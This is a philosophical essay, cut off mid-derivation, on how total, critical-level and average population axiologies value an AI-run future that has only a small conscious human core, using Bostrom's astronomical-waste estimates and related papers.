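# How small a conscious population could carry the value of an AI-run future

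## The question and the numbers used to answer it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist, with lives that go better or worse. One of its problems concerns a future run by AI systems that do the work, carry out the science and settle other stars, but have no conscious experience. This civilization also includes a small group of beings who do feel things, called the conscious core, which numbers about ten billion at most and possibly far fewer. Theories of population differ sharply on how much such a future is worth compared with one that has nobody in it and one full of conscious minds.

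### The scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the limiting case, which he called "a Disneyland with no children", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society with structures more intricate and more intelligent than anything now on Earth, but no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. The society would be an economic marvel, but nobody would be there to benefit.

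Bostrom more recently used the same Disneyland comparison to make a different point to Coda Story, a news outlet. He said machines would end up doing every practical job better than people, which might leave people as the consumers of what the machines produce. A Disneyland could run without human staff but would still need children to enjoy it. He did not say how many children, and he was not recommending a small number. He hoped for a future in which humans, animals and many kinds of AI live happily together.

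Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a civilization could combine this much intelligence with this little feeling. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that efficient thinking does not require consciousness. They compare it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which chose moves by expected chances of winning and would not have played any better if it had felt pleasure and pain. They picture a stretch of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy and no one feels any happiness about it. They put the chance that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would care about consciousness at well under one half, though they would not be shocked to be wrong. Humanity dies in their story, whereas the conscious core is a similar future in which some people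 remain, safe and living well.

Such a future could happen without anyone choosing it, if machines settle space and people stay home. There are also two decent reasons to choose it. One is certainty. Nobody seriously doubts that people are conscious, but whether AI systems can be is an open question. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reviews expert opinion on it. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, concluded that no current AI system is conscious and that there is no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfies the indicators. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, wrote in 2023 that serious candidates for conscious AI might exist within a decade. Even a serious candidate may feel nothing, so a civilization that relied on a wrong theory could fill the galaxy with digital minds that it mistakenly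 believed were conscious.

The other reason is the risk of suffering. If digital minds can feel, some of them may suffer, and because software is easy to copy, one bad design could be repeated an enormous number of times. Keeping the conscious population human, and running everything else on systems that feel nothing, lowers that risk, but only as far as people can tell which systems feel nothing, which is still an open question. Philosophers also disagree about how small a probability of consciousness they may ignore. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* contrasts a relaxed principle, which would set aside any system with less than (say) a 1% chance of mattering morally, with a cautious one, which would give some consideration to any system with a chance above zero. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long set the threshold at one in a thousand. Certifying a galaxy's worth of machinery to that standard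 sounds hard, but the scenario avoids the problem by stipulating that the AI in charge has no experience.

### Who can have welfare

All of this assumes that only conscious beings have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly only for them. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, traces an influential form of this assumption to Peter Singer, who held in 1993 that a being has welfare if and only if it is sentient. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, which is a little more than consciousness alone. Qureshi and Wiblin, summarising an interview with Mogensen for the 80,000 Hours podcast, give his example of a creature on the sea floor that experiences only faint brightness from the sun. The creature is conscious but might still have no moral claim on anyone. The members of the conscious core are sentient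 in Singer's sense, but the machines around them are not and so have no welfare, however clever they are.

Some philosophers reject the assumption. On the desire-fulfilment theory, one of the three major theories of well-being, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are fulfilled, and a desire need not be conscious. Someone can want a holiday for months and think of it only now and then. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford infer that a being with no experience at all could have welfare. One objection is that corporations arguably have aims too, yet few people believe that a company matters for its own sake. Mogensen defends a narrower version, which counts only desires that involve a positive emotion (or something like one) towards the thing desired, and argues that emotions can occur without conscious experience. Some AI systems might meet this condition, though it is much stricter.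 Mogensen (2025) also argues, in *Once More, Without Feeling*, that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare. If unfeeling machines had welfare, the "empty" future would not be empty, and any estimate of its value would have to include how well their existence goes for them. Autonomy without welfare would not change the welfare figures, but it would limit what people may do to the machines.

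### Lifetime welfare and how to rank populations

To compare futures, we need a measure of how well lives go. Lifetime welfare is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. It does not include usefulness to others, so a doctor can save thousands of patients and still have a wretched life. Zero is the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and lives below zero are bad. A score of 100 stands for an excellent human life. The arithmetic is the same whether an excellent life means a great deal of pleasure and little pain, as a hedonist would say, or also includes friendship or achievement.

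Using these numbers means assuming that one person's 40 is the same level of welfare as another's, and that the step from 40 to 50 is as big as the step from 90 to 100. Both assumptions are contestable, but a theory that adds up or averages the welfare of different people needs them.

When two outcomes contain exactly the same people, ranking them can be easy, because if everybody is better off in one of them, that one is better. When the outcomes contain different numbers of people, the ranking also depends on whether an extra life counts for anything, and for how much. A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist at different levels of welfare. For example, twenty billion people at welfare level 60 have more total welfare than ten billion at 100, but the people in the smaller population have better lives. Which population ranks higher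 depends on whether the theory ranks by total welfare or by how good the lives are.

An axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse but does not determine what anyone ought to do. A person can consistently hold that a universe full of happy minds would be better than a small core and deny that anyone has a duty to create it.

### The four futures

The population sizes come from an older argument about resources going to waste in space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives the stars could support if an advanced civilization settled them. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated that it contains roughly 10^13 (ten trillion) stars.

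For biological people he simply supposed that an average star could sustain about 10^10 of them, which is ten billion. Then:

10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people

For digital minds, which run as software on computers, the calculation has an extra step. Bostrom took an existing estimate of the computing power that a civilization could draw from one star, given advanced molecular nanotechnology and a computer the size of a planet: 10^42 operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain was 10^17 operations per second or less. Simulating the surroundings in enough detail to make experience seem normal would, he judged, not add much. So:

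10^42 operations per star ÷ 10^17 operations per mind = 10^25 minds per star

10^13 stars × 10^25 minds per star = 10^38 minds

Bostrom puts the loss at about 10^38 human lives for every century in which nobody settles the supercluster. In effect he counts one life per mind per century, so 10^23 biological people would count as 10^23 lives a century. The digital minds around a single star would outnumber the biological people around all ten trillion stars by a hundred to one.

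Four example futures follow from these figures. The Core future has one star's worth of people, 10^10, which is somewhat more than are alive on Earth today.

| Future | Who is conscious | Conscious lives a century | Lifetime welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nobody | 0 | none |
| Core | People around one star | 10^10 | 100 |
| Settled | People around every star in the supercluster | 10^23 | 100 |
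| Digital | Digital minds around every star in the supercluster | 10^38 | 100 |

AI without conscious experience runs all four futures, with the same technology and the same reach, so the futures differ in their conscious populations. The Settled future has ten trillion conscious lives for each one in the Core future, and the Digital future has a thousand trillion for each one in the Settled future. The Core future's ten billion is a generous figure for a small core. If its population were a few million instead, the first ratio would be at least a thousand times larger.

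These numbers are rough, as Bostrom says, and what mattered for his purposes was that they are huge. He assumes 10^10 people per star without deriving the figure, and the brain estimate could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. Shiller (2026) prefers Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. That figure would raise the Digital future to 10^40 lives a century. Bostrom also cites Milan Ćirković's estimate of at least 10^46 lives a century, but he set it aside because it requires a civilization to put all the lost entropy of the supercluster to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. The supercluster is also only a small part of what a civilization could colonize. None of these corrections changes the order of the four futures. The estimates would have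 to be wrong by a factor of 10^15 to bring the Digital future down to the size of the Settled one.

Two other features of the table are stipulated. The four futures last equally long, and so do the lives in them, so the ratio between any two populations is the same over one century as over a billion years. Every life also scores 100. Bostrom assumed only that the lives would be worth living, and called this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that most present lives already are. The table's assumption that everybody has an excellent life is much stronger, but it holds quality fixed, so that only the number of lives affects the comparison. It probably also favors the biological futures, if Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, are right that machine minds could escape some of the limits that human biology puts on welfare.

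Unlike the Settled future, the Digital future depends on digital minds being able to be conscious. If they cannot, its 10^38 programs would run, talk and make plans without feeling anything, and it would be the Empty future with more computing. Bostrom's calculation assumes that a simulated mind has experiences like a human's, which no amount of computing power can establish. Carlsmith's figure is for matching what the brain can do, which is different from having experiences. Bostrom offered the biological estimate because of this kind of doubt, since it does not depend on minds in computers. Anyone who thinks software cannot feel can ignore the last row of the table and still have a future with ten trillion times the population of the Core.

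### How far away these numbers are

Shiller asked how many digital minds there will be by 2050, a much nearer-term question. He counted a system as a digital mind if it showed enough of five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate a physical or digital environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He chose traits that make a system look like a candidate for moral concern and left open whether the systems he counted would be conscious.

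He made the estimate in two ways. In the first, he listed uses people might have for such systems, including companionship, office work, games and research, and modeled when each product would arrive and how many customers would adopt it. Adding up the medians gives 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The average for 2050 is far higher, at 12.1 billion, and the upper end of the range is about 91 billion.

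In the median case, most digital minds are sociable consumer products such as virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in computer games. The average is high because of less likely scenarios in which companies replace office workers with large numbers of digital minds, or people fill simulated worlds with inhabitants. Shiller argues that social uses grow with the human population because each person can use only so many friends, but that work has no such limit.

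His second method starts from the supply of AI chips. It projects the world's total computing power, assumes that some fraction of it goes to digital minds, and divides by the computing that one mind needs. With moderate growth, a fraction of 0.01%, and minds that need no more computing than a small language model, this gives 2.3 billion digital minds in 2050, not far from the first method's median. Shiller calls the whole exercise highly preliminary, and his ranges span several orders of magnitude.

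The projections fall far short of the ceilings. The median for 2050 is about an eighth of the population of the Core future. The most extreme combination he tabulates, with very fast growth in chips and a tenth of all computing power going to the kind of mind that needs the least of it, gives a population of about 2 × 10^14. The Settled future's population is still about 450 million times larger, and the Digital future's is about 4.5 × 10^23 times larger. Under moderate growth, all the AI chips on Earth in 2050 would perform around 3 × 10^25 operations per second, and Bostrom's figure for one star is about 3 × 10^16 times that.

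Shiller counts digital minds by their outward traits, so his billion or so could all be the unfeeling AIs in the scenario, serving as company and staff for a conscious core of people. They could also be the first few inhabitants of something like the Digital future. He suggests that the systems with the most economic potential, artificial researchers and workers, may have the weakest claim to be minds, because it is unclear that their jobs require a personality or much agency, and companies would rather not sell a product that looks like a slave.

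## What a small conscious population is worth when welfare is summed

The simplest way to get from a head count to a value is to add. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the lifetime welfare of one being who ever lives. Everyone in the four futures has a lifetime welfare of 100, so the sum is the number of lives times 100. The Core future is therefore worth 10^10 × 100 = 10^12 units per century, the Settled future 10^25, and the Digital future 10^40. The Empty future is worth zero because it has no welfare to add.

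The classical utilitarians from Hutcheson to Sidgwick arguably held this view, and it still has defenders (Tarsney and Thomas 2024, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*). Its appeal is the thought that if a good life is a good thing, then more good lives mean more good. Thomas (2016) puts this as "more is better" in *Topics in Population Ethics*.

### A tiny share and a large sum

The Core future has 10^-13 (one ten-trillionth) of the value of the Settled future and 10^-28 of the value of the Digital future. A core of one million people would have 10^8 units a century, or 10^-17 of the Settled future's value.

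We can define "one ten-trillionth of the value" using gambles, as *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) does for such quantities. In that paper, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction is better than having the other for certain. By the same rule, someone who ranks risky prospects by their expected total welfare should be indifferent between the Core future for certain and a one in ten trillion chance of the Settled future, with the Empty future otherwise. If the Digital future replaces the Settled future in this gamble, the equivalent chance is one in 10^28.

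Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that views like the total view can seem fanatical. In their example, one option is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The other is a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and wonderfully happy lives in one solar system. On the total view the gamble is far better, even though the safe option has ten times the population of the Core future. Discomfort with such gambles is one motive for bounded views, which limit how much value good lives can add.

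The core still has great value. Its 10^12 units are ten billion excellent lives, and only an enormous loss could outweigh them. In a case Thomas describes, something will vaporize the Earth next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless everyone now alive goes through a period of suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. If they do, humanity continues for a thousand generations. If the suffering lowers the welfare of each of ten billion people by 100 units, the total loss is 10^12 units, and one century of the Core future would make up for it.

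A total utilitarian would go to great lengths to keep the core from dying out, but would still regard a future with only the core in it as an almost complete failure, because an excellent life adds 100 whether it is the first or the trillionth. Settling a second star with another ten billion people would add as much value as having the first ten billion instead of nobody. A safe and happy core achieves the continuation of humanity but not its expansion, and Greaves and Ord write that the total view, other things equal, makes both extremely important.

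### Why it does not matter who else exists

On the total view, the core contributes the same 10^12 units whatever else the universe contains. The property behind this is separability, which Tarsney and Thomas define as follows. Take two populations, X and Y, and a third, Z, that will exist either way. A theory is separable if X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Here Z is the background population: past people, animals, possible aliens and anyone else whom the choice does not affect. On the total view Z adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels:

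V(X + Z) − V(Y + Z) = V(X) − V(Y)

The Core future is therefore worth 10^12 units a century more than the Empty one, whether humans are alone or a trillion alien civilizations are flourishing elsewhere. This is useful because nobody knows how many aliens there are or how they are doing.

The total view is separable because it is additive. The value of a population is a sum with one term for each life, and each term depends only on how well that life goes. Tarsney and Thomas write the term as f(w). On the total view f(w) is simply w. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, use a curve that rises more slowly as w gets higher. The shape of the curve makes no difference to the core's share, as long as the lives in both futures are equally good and count as positive:

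n × f(100) ÷ (N × f(100)) = n ÷ N

If one future has ten billion people and the other has 10^23, the core's share is 10^-13 for every such f. Anyone who wants that share to be larger must either deny that the lives in the bigger future are as good or reject summing welfare.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to resources. On what they call linear views, value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilization uses well, and each region of space contributes on its own. They count 20 billion galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could affect. Assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use, an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A conscious core around one star would achieve far less, even if its machines had settled every other star within reach, because nobody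 at those stars would have any welfare to add to the sum.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of resources probably produce much more value per unit of resources than nearly all the others. A civilization could therefore fill every galaxy within reach with happy beings and still lose most of the possible value because it ran slightly the wrong kind of mind. If they are right, the Digital future at 100 per life may be well short of the best feasible future, in which case the core's share of the possible value would be smaller than 10^-28.

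### The Repugnant Conclusion

The main objection to the total view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

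His ten billion is also the population of the Core future. Suppose a life at welfare 1 is barely worth living. The Core future is worth 10^12 units a century, so more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 would be worth more. If all 10^23 lives in the Settled future were at 1, their sum would be a hundred billion times the core's. Welfare per life in the Digital population could be much lower and still match the core's total. It would need only 10^-26 units per life, which an excellent life accumulates in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second if welfare builds up evenly over a hundred years.

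Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares the large sum to a great mass of milk in a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop. He also points out that rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which seems to follow from the weaker claim that anyone's existence is in itself good if that person's life is worth living.

*The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also lays out an argument that gets there in small steps. It starts with the Core future, which has ten billion people at 100. It is hard to see how adding ten billion more at 40 could make things worse, since their lives are worth living and they take nothing from anyone. Average welfare is then 70. An outcome with all twenty billion people at 75 looks better still, because welfare is equal and both the total and the average are higher. If every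 outcome is comparable with every other, it follows that twenty billion people at 75 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps often enough leads to an outcome in which everyone has a life barely worth living.

Rejecting the conclusion means rejecting one of the steps. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion violates some other principle that seemed plausible on its own. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, thinks that choosing a theory means choosing which intuition one is least reluctant to give up.

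Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defend the total view, give up the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant. As *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* reconstructs his argument, Tännsjö holds that the lives in the enormous population are no different from the lives of privileged people today. If so, most readers have misjudged where zero falls on the welfare scale. Many lives that seem near 100 would be just above zero, and a huge population of them would look much less dreary.

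A group of 29, mostly philosophers and economists, gave a more cautious reply in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). They agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion, and that its other properties matter and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and their reasons for the shared position differ. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion because people cannot grasp very large numbers. People may also picture themselves in the populations they are comparing and so favor the one where they would live well, or they may take "barely worth living" to mean a life that is actually bad.

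Parfit answered the point about large numbers by arguing that people can understand the belief that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones, even if they can't imagine the number. That is true, but understanding a belief does not make it reliable, and a population of 10^38 is far outside anyone's experience. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit later called his earlier reasoning a mistake, on the grounds that nobody can reject strong arguments just by calling their conclusions implausible.

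The group also argues that the conclusion may never matter in practice, because the much larger population could be impossible. That may be true for climate policy on one planet, but the argument is weaker for a civilization choosing what to do with 10^13 stars, where the large population could be a real option. A total utilitarian would still prefer the same number of lives at level 100, and would choose drab lives only if a hundred of them at level 1 used fewer resources than one life at 100.

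In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online discussion of the joint paper, one commenter complained that the paper contained little argument and relied on the authority of its signatories. Dean Spears, one of the 29, replied that it takes a substantive position and that collaborative statements are common in other fields. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, warned readers not to infer a consensus from the signatures, because many philosophers still reject the total view outright.

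Parfit's preferred escape was to keep the claim that each additional worthwhile life adds value, which doesn't diminish as the population grows, but to deny that any number of much poorer lives could outrank many excellent ones. On this "lexical" view, the Core future would be better than any number of drab lives. Thomas argues that the two claims conflict. Let Z be a huge population of drab lives, and let Z+ contain ten times as many. Compare Z+ for certain with a gamble that yields the Core future with some tiny probability and Z otherwise. If the probability is small enough, Z+ for certain is surely better. But then the Core future's advantage over Z can be only so many times as large as Z+'s advantage over Z (say, a million times). If additional lives never lose value, a population a trillion times the size of Z+ has an advantage over Z more than a million times as large as Z+'s, so it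 is better than the Core future. A defender could insist that even one chance in a trillion trillion of the Core future is worth more than the certain improvement from Z to Z+, but that is hard to believe.

Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion does very little to strengthen the case for the core. Parfit's objection concerns large populations whose lives are barely worth living, and the lives in the Settled and Digital futures are excellent. Someone can share that objection and still agree that 10^23 people with a welfare of 100 each are ten trillion times as good as 10^10 people with the same welfare.

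### Subtracting a critical level

Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, at least in its original form, without giving up addition. Each life adds its welfare minus a fixed positive level, c:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

A life above the critical level c makes the outcome better, a life at c makes no difference, and a life below c makes the outcome worse, even if it is good for the person living it. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a view of this kind. The total view is the special case in which c is zero. According to Plant, MacAskill adopts a critical level that is "low but positive". Plant considers this practically identical to the total view.

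Suppose that c is 20. The sums for one century are then:

| Future | Lifetime welfare of each | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 0 | 0 |
| Core | 100 | 10^12 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Settled | 100 | 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Digital | 100 | 10^40 | 8 × 10^39 |
| Digital, with poorer lives | 10 | 10^39 | −10^39 |

If the digital lives are at 100, the critical level takes the same 20 units from every life in every future, and the core's share of the Digital future's value stays at 10^-28. If the digital lives are at 10, each one subtracts 10 from the total, so the Core future ranks first and the Digital future ranks below the Empty future.

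In general, a small population of n lives at welfare w₁ is better than a large population of N lives at w₂ when

n(w₁ − c) > N(w₂ − c)

Because N is so much larger than n, the ranking depends almost entirely on whether w₂ is above or below c. With a critical level of 20, the Core future ranks above the Digital one only if the digital lives have welfare below about 20 + 8 × 10^-27. At 21, the Digital future has more than 10^26 times the Core future's value. If the lives in both populations are equally good, the smaller population can be better only when c is higher than their welfare, and then both are worse than nothing. So no critical level ranks the Core future above both the Empty future and the Settled future.

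Thornley objects to this kind of sharp cutoff in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. A long, turbulent life could be just above the critical level, and the pain of one more hangnail could take it just below. On a critical-level view, a single life without the hangnail is then better than any number of lives with it. In the Digital future, lowering each mind's welfare from 20.01 to 19.99 changes the total value from 10^36 to −10^36. The total view has the same kind of cutoff at zero, so this objection is no reason to prefer it.

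Digital lives could fall below the critical level even if they were very happy, because c applies to whole lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital beings that someone runs for one task and then shuts down, and note that a future full of happy but very short lives might have negative value on a critical-level view. Suppose that each century-long digital life at 100 gives way to ten successive lives of ten years at 10. On the total view nothing changes, since 10^39 lives at 10 still make 10^40 units. With a critical level of 20, the value drops from 8 × 10^39 to −10^40. (The same deduction for each life favors a few large minds over many small ones.)

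Much then depends on what counts as one life, which is hard to decide for software that can stop and restart. In another paper, Thornley compares creating an entirely new person, Bukayo, with creating someone who may count as a continuation of an earlier person, Tut. Bukayo's life would be slightly better, so on the total view it is better to create Bukayo. On a critical-level view, that is true only if the other option does not resume Tut's life, because resuming a life does not bring another deduction of 20.

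### Good lives that make things worse

Greaves describes the choice of critical level, c, as a dilemma. If c is low, a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion returns, because any population, however good, is worse than some huge population with lives just above c. With c at 20, a little over 800 billion lives at 21 are better than the Core future. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 21 is. A defender can make it less repugnant by raising c until lives just above it are clearly good, but then more good lives fall below c and count against the outcome.

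This leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Suppose ten billion people live in torment at −100. With a critical level of 20, each contributes −120, for a total of −1.2 × 10^12. Each life at 10 contributes −10, so more than 120 billion people with modestly good lives would be worse than the ten billion in torment. The Digital future with lives at 10 would be almost 10^27 times as bad as a tormented core, although everyone in it has a life worth living.

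Parfit considers the name "Sadistic Conclusion" unfair, because people who hold this view would regret the existence of the people in torment. He nonetheless writes that he cannot see how the view could be true. Another defense is that the average view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, as Greaves shows. This weakens the objection for someone choosing between the average view and a critical-level view, but not for someone considering the total view, which never ranks a bad life above a good one. Lowering c also helps. With c at 1, only lives that are barely worth living count against the outcome, but the view is then so close to the total view that it hardly avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

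### When there is no answer

Some philosophers replace the single critical level with a range. One motive is the idea, expressed in Jan Narveson's slogan, that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. As Thornley states the rule, one population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every critical level in the range. If each population has the higher value at some levels, neither is better, and they are not equally good either. John Broome, who defends a range, interprets these cases as indeterminate, while Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz say that the two populations are "on a par".

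Thornley's example compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at level 2. If the critical level subtracted from each person's welfare is 0, the three are better, by 6 to 5, but if it is 4, the one is better, by 1 to −6. If the range of critical levels includes both 0 and 4, the two populations can't be ranked.

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 20. If the digital lives are at 100, the Digital future is better than the Core future at every level in the range, so the theory ranks it higher. If they are at 10, the Digital future is better at level 0 (10^39 against 10^12) but worse at level 20 (−10^39 against 8 × 10^11), so the theory does not rank the two. It does not rank that Digital future against the Empty one either. The range avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because lives at 10 no longer make an outcome worse, so no number of them is worse than a population in torment.

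But adding lives within the range can cancel out real losses. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy", and with populations as large as those in the four futures, it can cancel out very large losses. Suppose all ten billion people in the Core future fell from 100 to −100 and 10^38 digital minds were added at 10. The change would be an enormous improvement at a critical level of 0 and an enormous loss at 20. So on the range view the new outcome is not worse, even though the original ten billion people are now in torment. Broome and Thornley find such results troubling, while Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Johan Gustafsson accept them.

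Thornley adds that lives with no good or bad features, such as a minute of dreamless sleep, can do the same canceling if they fall within the range. He would rather place the imprecision within lives. He thinks there is often no exact truth about how much of a good outweighs a given amount of a bad, and that this is why some lives and populations can't be compared.

A much wider range would answer the objection that the core is a tiny fraction of what was possible. A range from 0 to 120 would include lives at 100, so the Settled future would be better than the Core future at 0 but worse at 120, and therefore no longer better overall. But the core's value would be 10^12 at 0 and −2 × 10^11 at 120, so the Core future would no longer be better than the Empty one.

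## What it is worth when welfare is averaged

The average view divides the total by the number of lives. The value of an outcome is the mean lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n

Under averaging, twenty billion people at 60 rank below ten billion at 100. A population of lives barely worth living, however large, ranks below the Core future as long as nobody else exists. Averaging therefore looks like the obvious theory for someone who thinks a small, happy core is enough, but the core's ranking depends on who else is included in the average.

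### When only the future counts

If the average covers only future lives, the Core, Settled and Digital futures all score 100, because everyone in them has a welfare of 100. A core of a million people would also score 100, as would a future containing only one person, with a welfare of 100.

The Empty future has no score because its average welfare would be zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas set empty worlds aside because average utilitarianism does not evaluate them. Anyone who averages only future welfare needs a separate rule to rank one excellent life above none.

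A larger population can't make up for even a slight loss of quality. If the digital lives were at 99.9, the Core future would be better than the Digital one, and so would a future with a single person at 100. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, applies the same reasoning to the whole of history. The best history might contain only Eve and Adam, and it would be worse if a billion billion other people lived instead, all almost as well. He finds this hard to believe but not absurd, since it is in one way bad that nobody's life is quite as good as theirs would have been. He does find it absurd that adding the billion billion people to Eve and Adam would also make the outcome worse. The added people would have wonderful lives and take nothing from anyone, but they would lower the average.

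### Counting the people who have already lived

The average view as defined covers everyone who ever lives, and most of the people born so far have died. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, the usual source, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, including the eight billion then alive. It projects 118.8 billion by 2035, so the figure has hardly changed since 2022.

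The estimate that 117 billion people have ever lived is partly guesswork. No demographic data exist for more than 99% of human history, so the method multiplies assumed birth rates by assumed population sizes. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method and questions the very low life expectancy behind it. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* says the figure seems far too small.

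Nobody knows how well these lives went, so the calculation below assumes an average lifetime welfare of 10. According to the Population Reference Bureau, life expectancy at birth was probably about ten years for most of history. If a hundred excellent years are worth 100 and welfare builds up evenly, ten equally good years are worth 10. Most short lives were presumably less good than that and many recent ones were better, so 10 is a round guess. For simplicity, the calculation uses the same average for people now alive.

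The Empty future now has a score, which is 10. One century of the Core future adds ten billion lives at 100:

(117 billion × 10 + 10 billion × 100) ÷ 127 billion ≈ 17

The average reaches 51 if the core lasts ten centuries, 91 if it lasts a hundred and 99 if it lasts a thousand. The averages for the Settled and Digital futures are within a billionth of a point of 100 after one century. The Settled future is therefore far better than the Core future over one century, but only about one point better over a thousand centuries. On the total view, the Settled future would still be ten trillion times as good.

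The same arithmetic shows how many lives the core needs. Let B be the number of background lives and b their average welfare, and let the core add n lives at welfare w. To bring the overall average up to a share q of the core's own level, n has to satisfy:

(Bb + nw) ÷ (B + n) = qw

Solving for n gives:

n = B(qw − b) ÷ ((1 − q)w)

If the 117 billion people who have lived so far had an average welfare of 10 and people in the core have 100, average welfare across all past and new lives reaches 99% of the core's level after 89 new lives for each past one, or about 10^13 new lives. The Core future produces that many in a little over 100,000 years. Reaching half the core's level takes only about 94 billion new lives, or less than 1,000 years, while reaching 99.9% takes about 10^14 lives. A core of a million people would need a billion years to reach 99%.

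The number of new lives needed per past life is fairly stable. Doubling the number of past people doubles the total needed, and lowering their welfare from 10 to 0 raises the number per past life from 89 to 99. If humans are the only beings that count, a modest core that lasts long enough comes very close to the best average any of the four futures can reach.

### Adding animals and aliens

Humans are a small part of the background population if other animals have welfare too. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time and that one in ten dies each year, a deliberately low rate. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20.

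Some people think a mouse should count for less than a human. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts the estimate to about 10^13 human equivalents, which is still almost a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived.

Aliens could outnumber all of them. On current evidence, the universe is at least a hundred times as large as the part that people could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of that life should be out of reach. Suppose our civilization could become the Digital future and last a billion years, producing 10^45 lives. If aliens outnumber those lives by a hundred to one, the background population is 10^47. This estimate is speculative, as Tarsney and Thomas say of all alien civilizations, whereas the past animals certainly existed.

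The table applies the formula to each background separately. The last column is the rise in the average from a billion years of the Core future, divided by the rise from a billion years of the Digital future. The welfare figures for animals and aliens are assumptions.

| Background | Lives | Average welfare | Lives at 100 needed for an average of 99 | Time the Core future would take | Core's gain as a share of the Digital future's |
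|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 1.17 × 10^11 | 10 | 10^13 | 100,000 years | 99.9999% |
| Past mammals, weighted | 10^13 | 0 | 10^15 | 10 million years | 99.99% |
| Past mammals, unweighted | 6.6 × 10^17 | 0 | 6.5 × 10^19 | 650 billion years | 13% |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10^20 | 0 | 5 × 10^22 | 500 trillion years | 0.02% |
| Aliens | 10^47 | 50 | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^40 years | 10^-28 |

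The core's share depends on which beings outside the core count toward the average. If only humans count, a billion years of the Core future achieves nearly all of the value. If every past vertebrate counts equally, it achieves one part in five thousand, while the Settled future would reach an average of 99 in half a century. If the aliens are included, the share is 10^-28, the same as on the total view.

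### How averaging turns into adding

Tarsney and Thomas proved that this is no coincidence. Subtract the old average from the new one to find what n additional lives at welfare w contribute:

(Bb + nw) ÷ (B + n) − b = n(w − b) ÷ (n + B)

If B is much larger than n, then n + B is almost the same as B, and the change is close to

n(w − b) ÷ B

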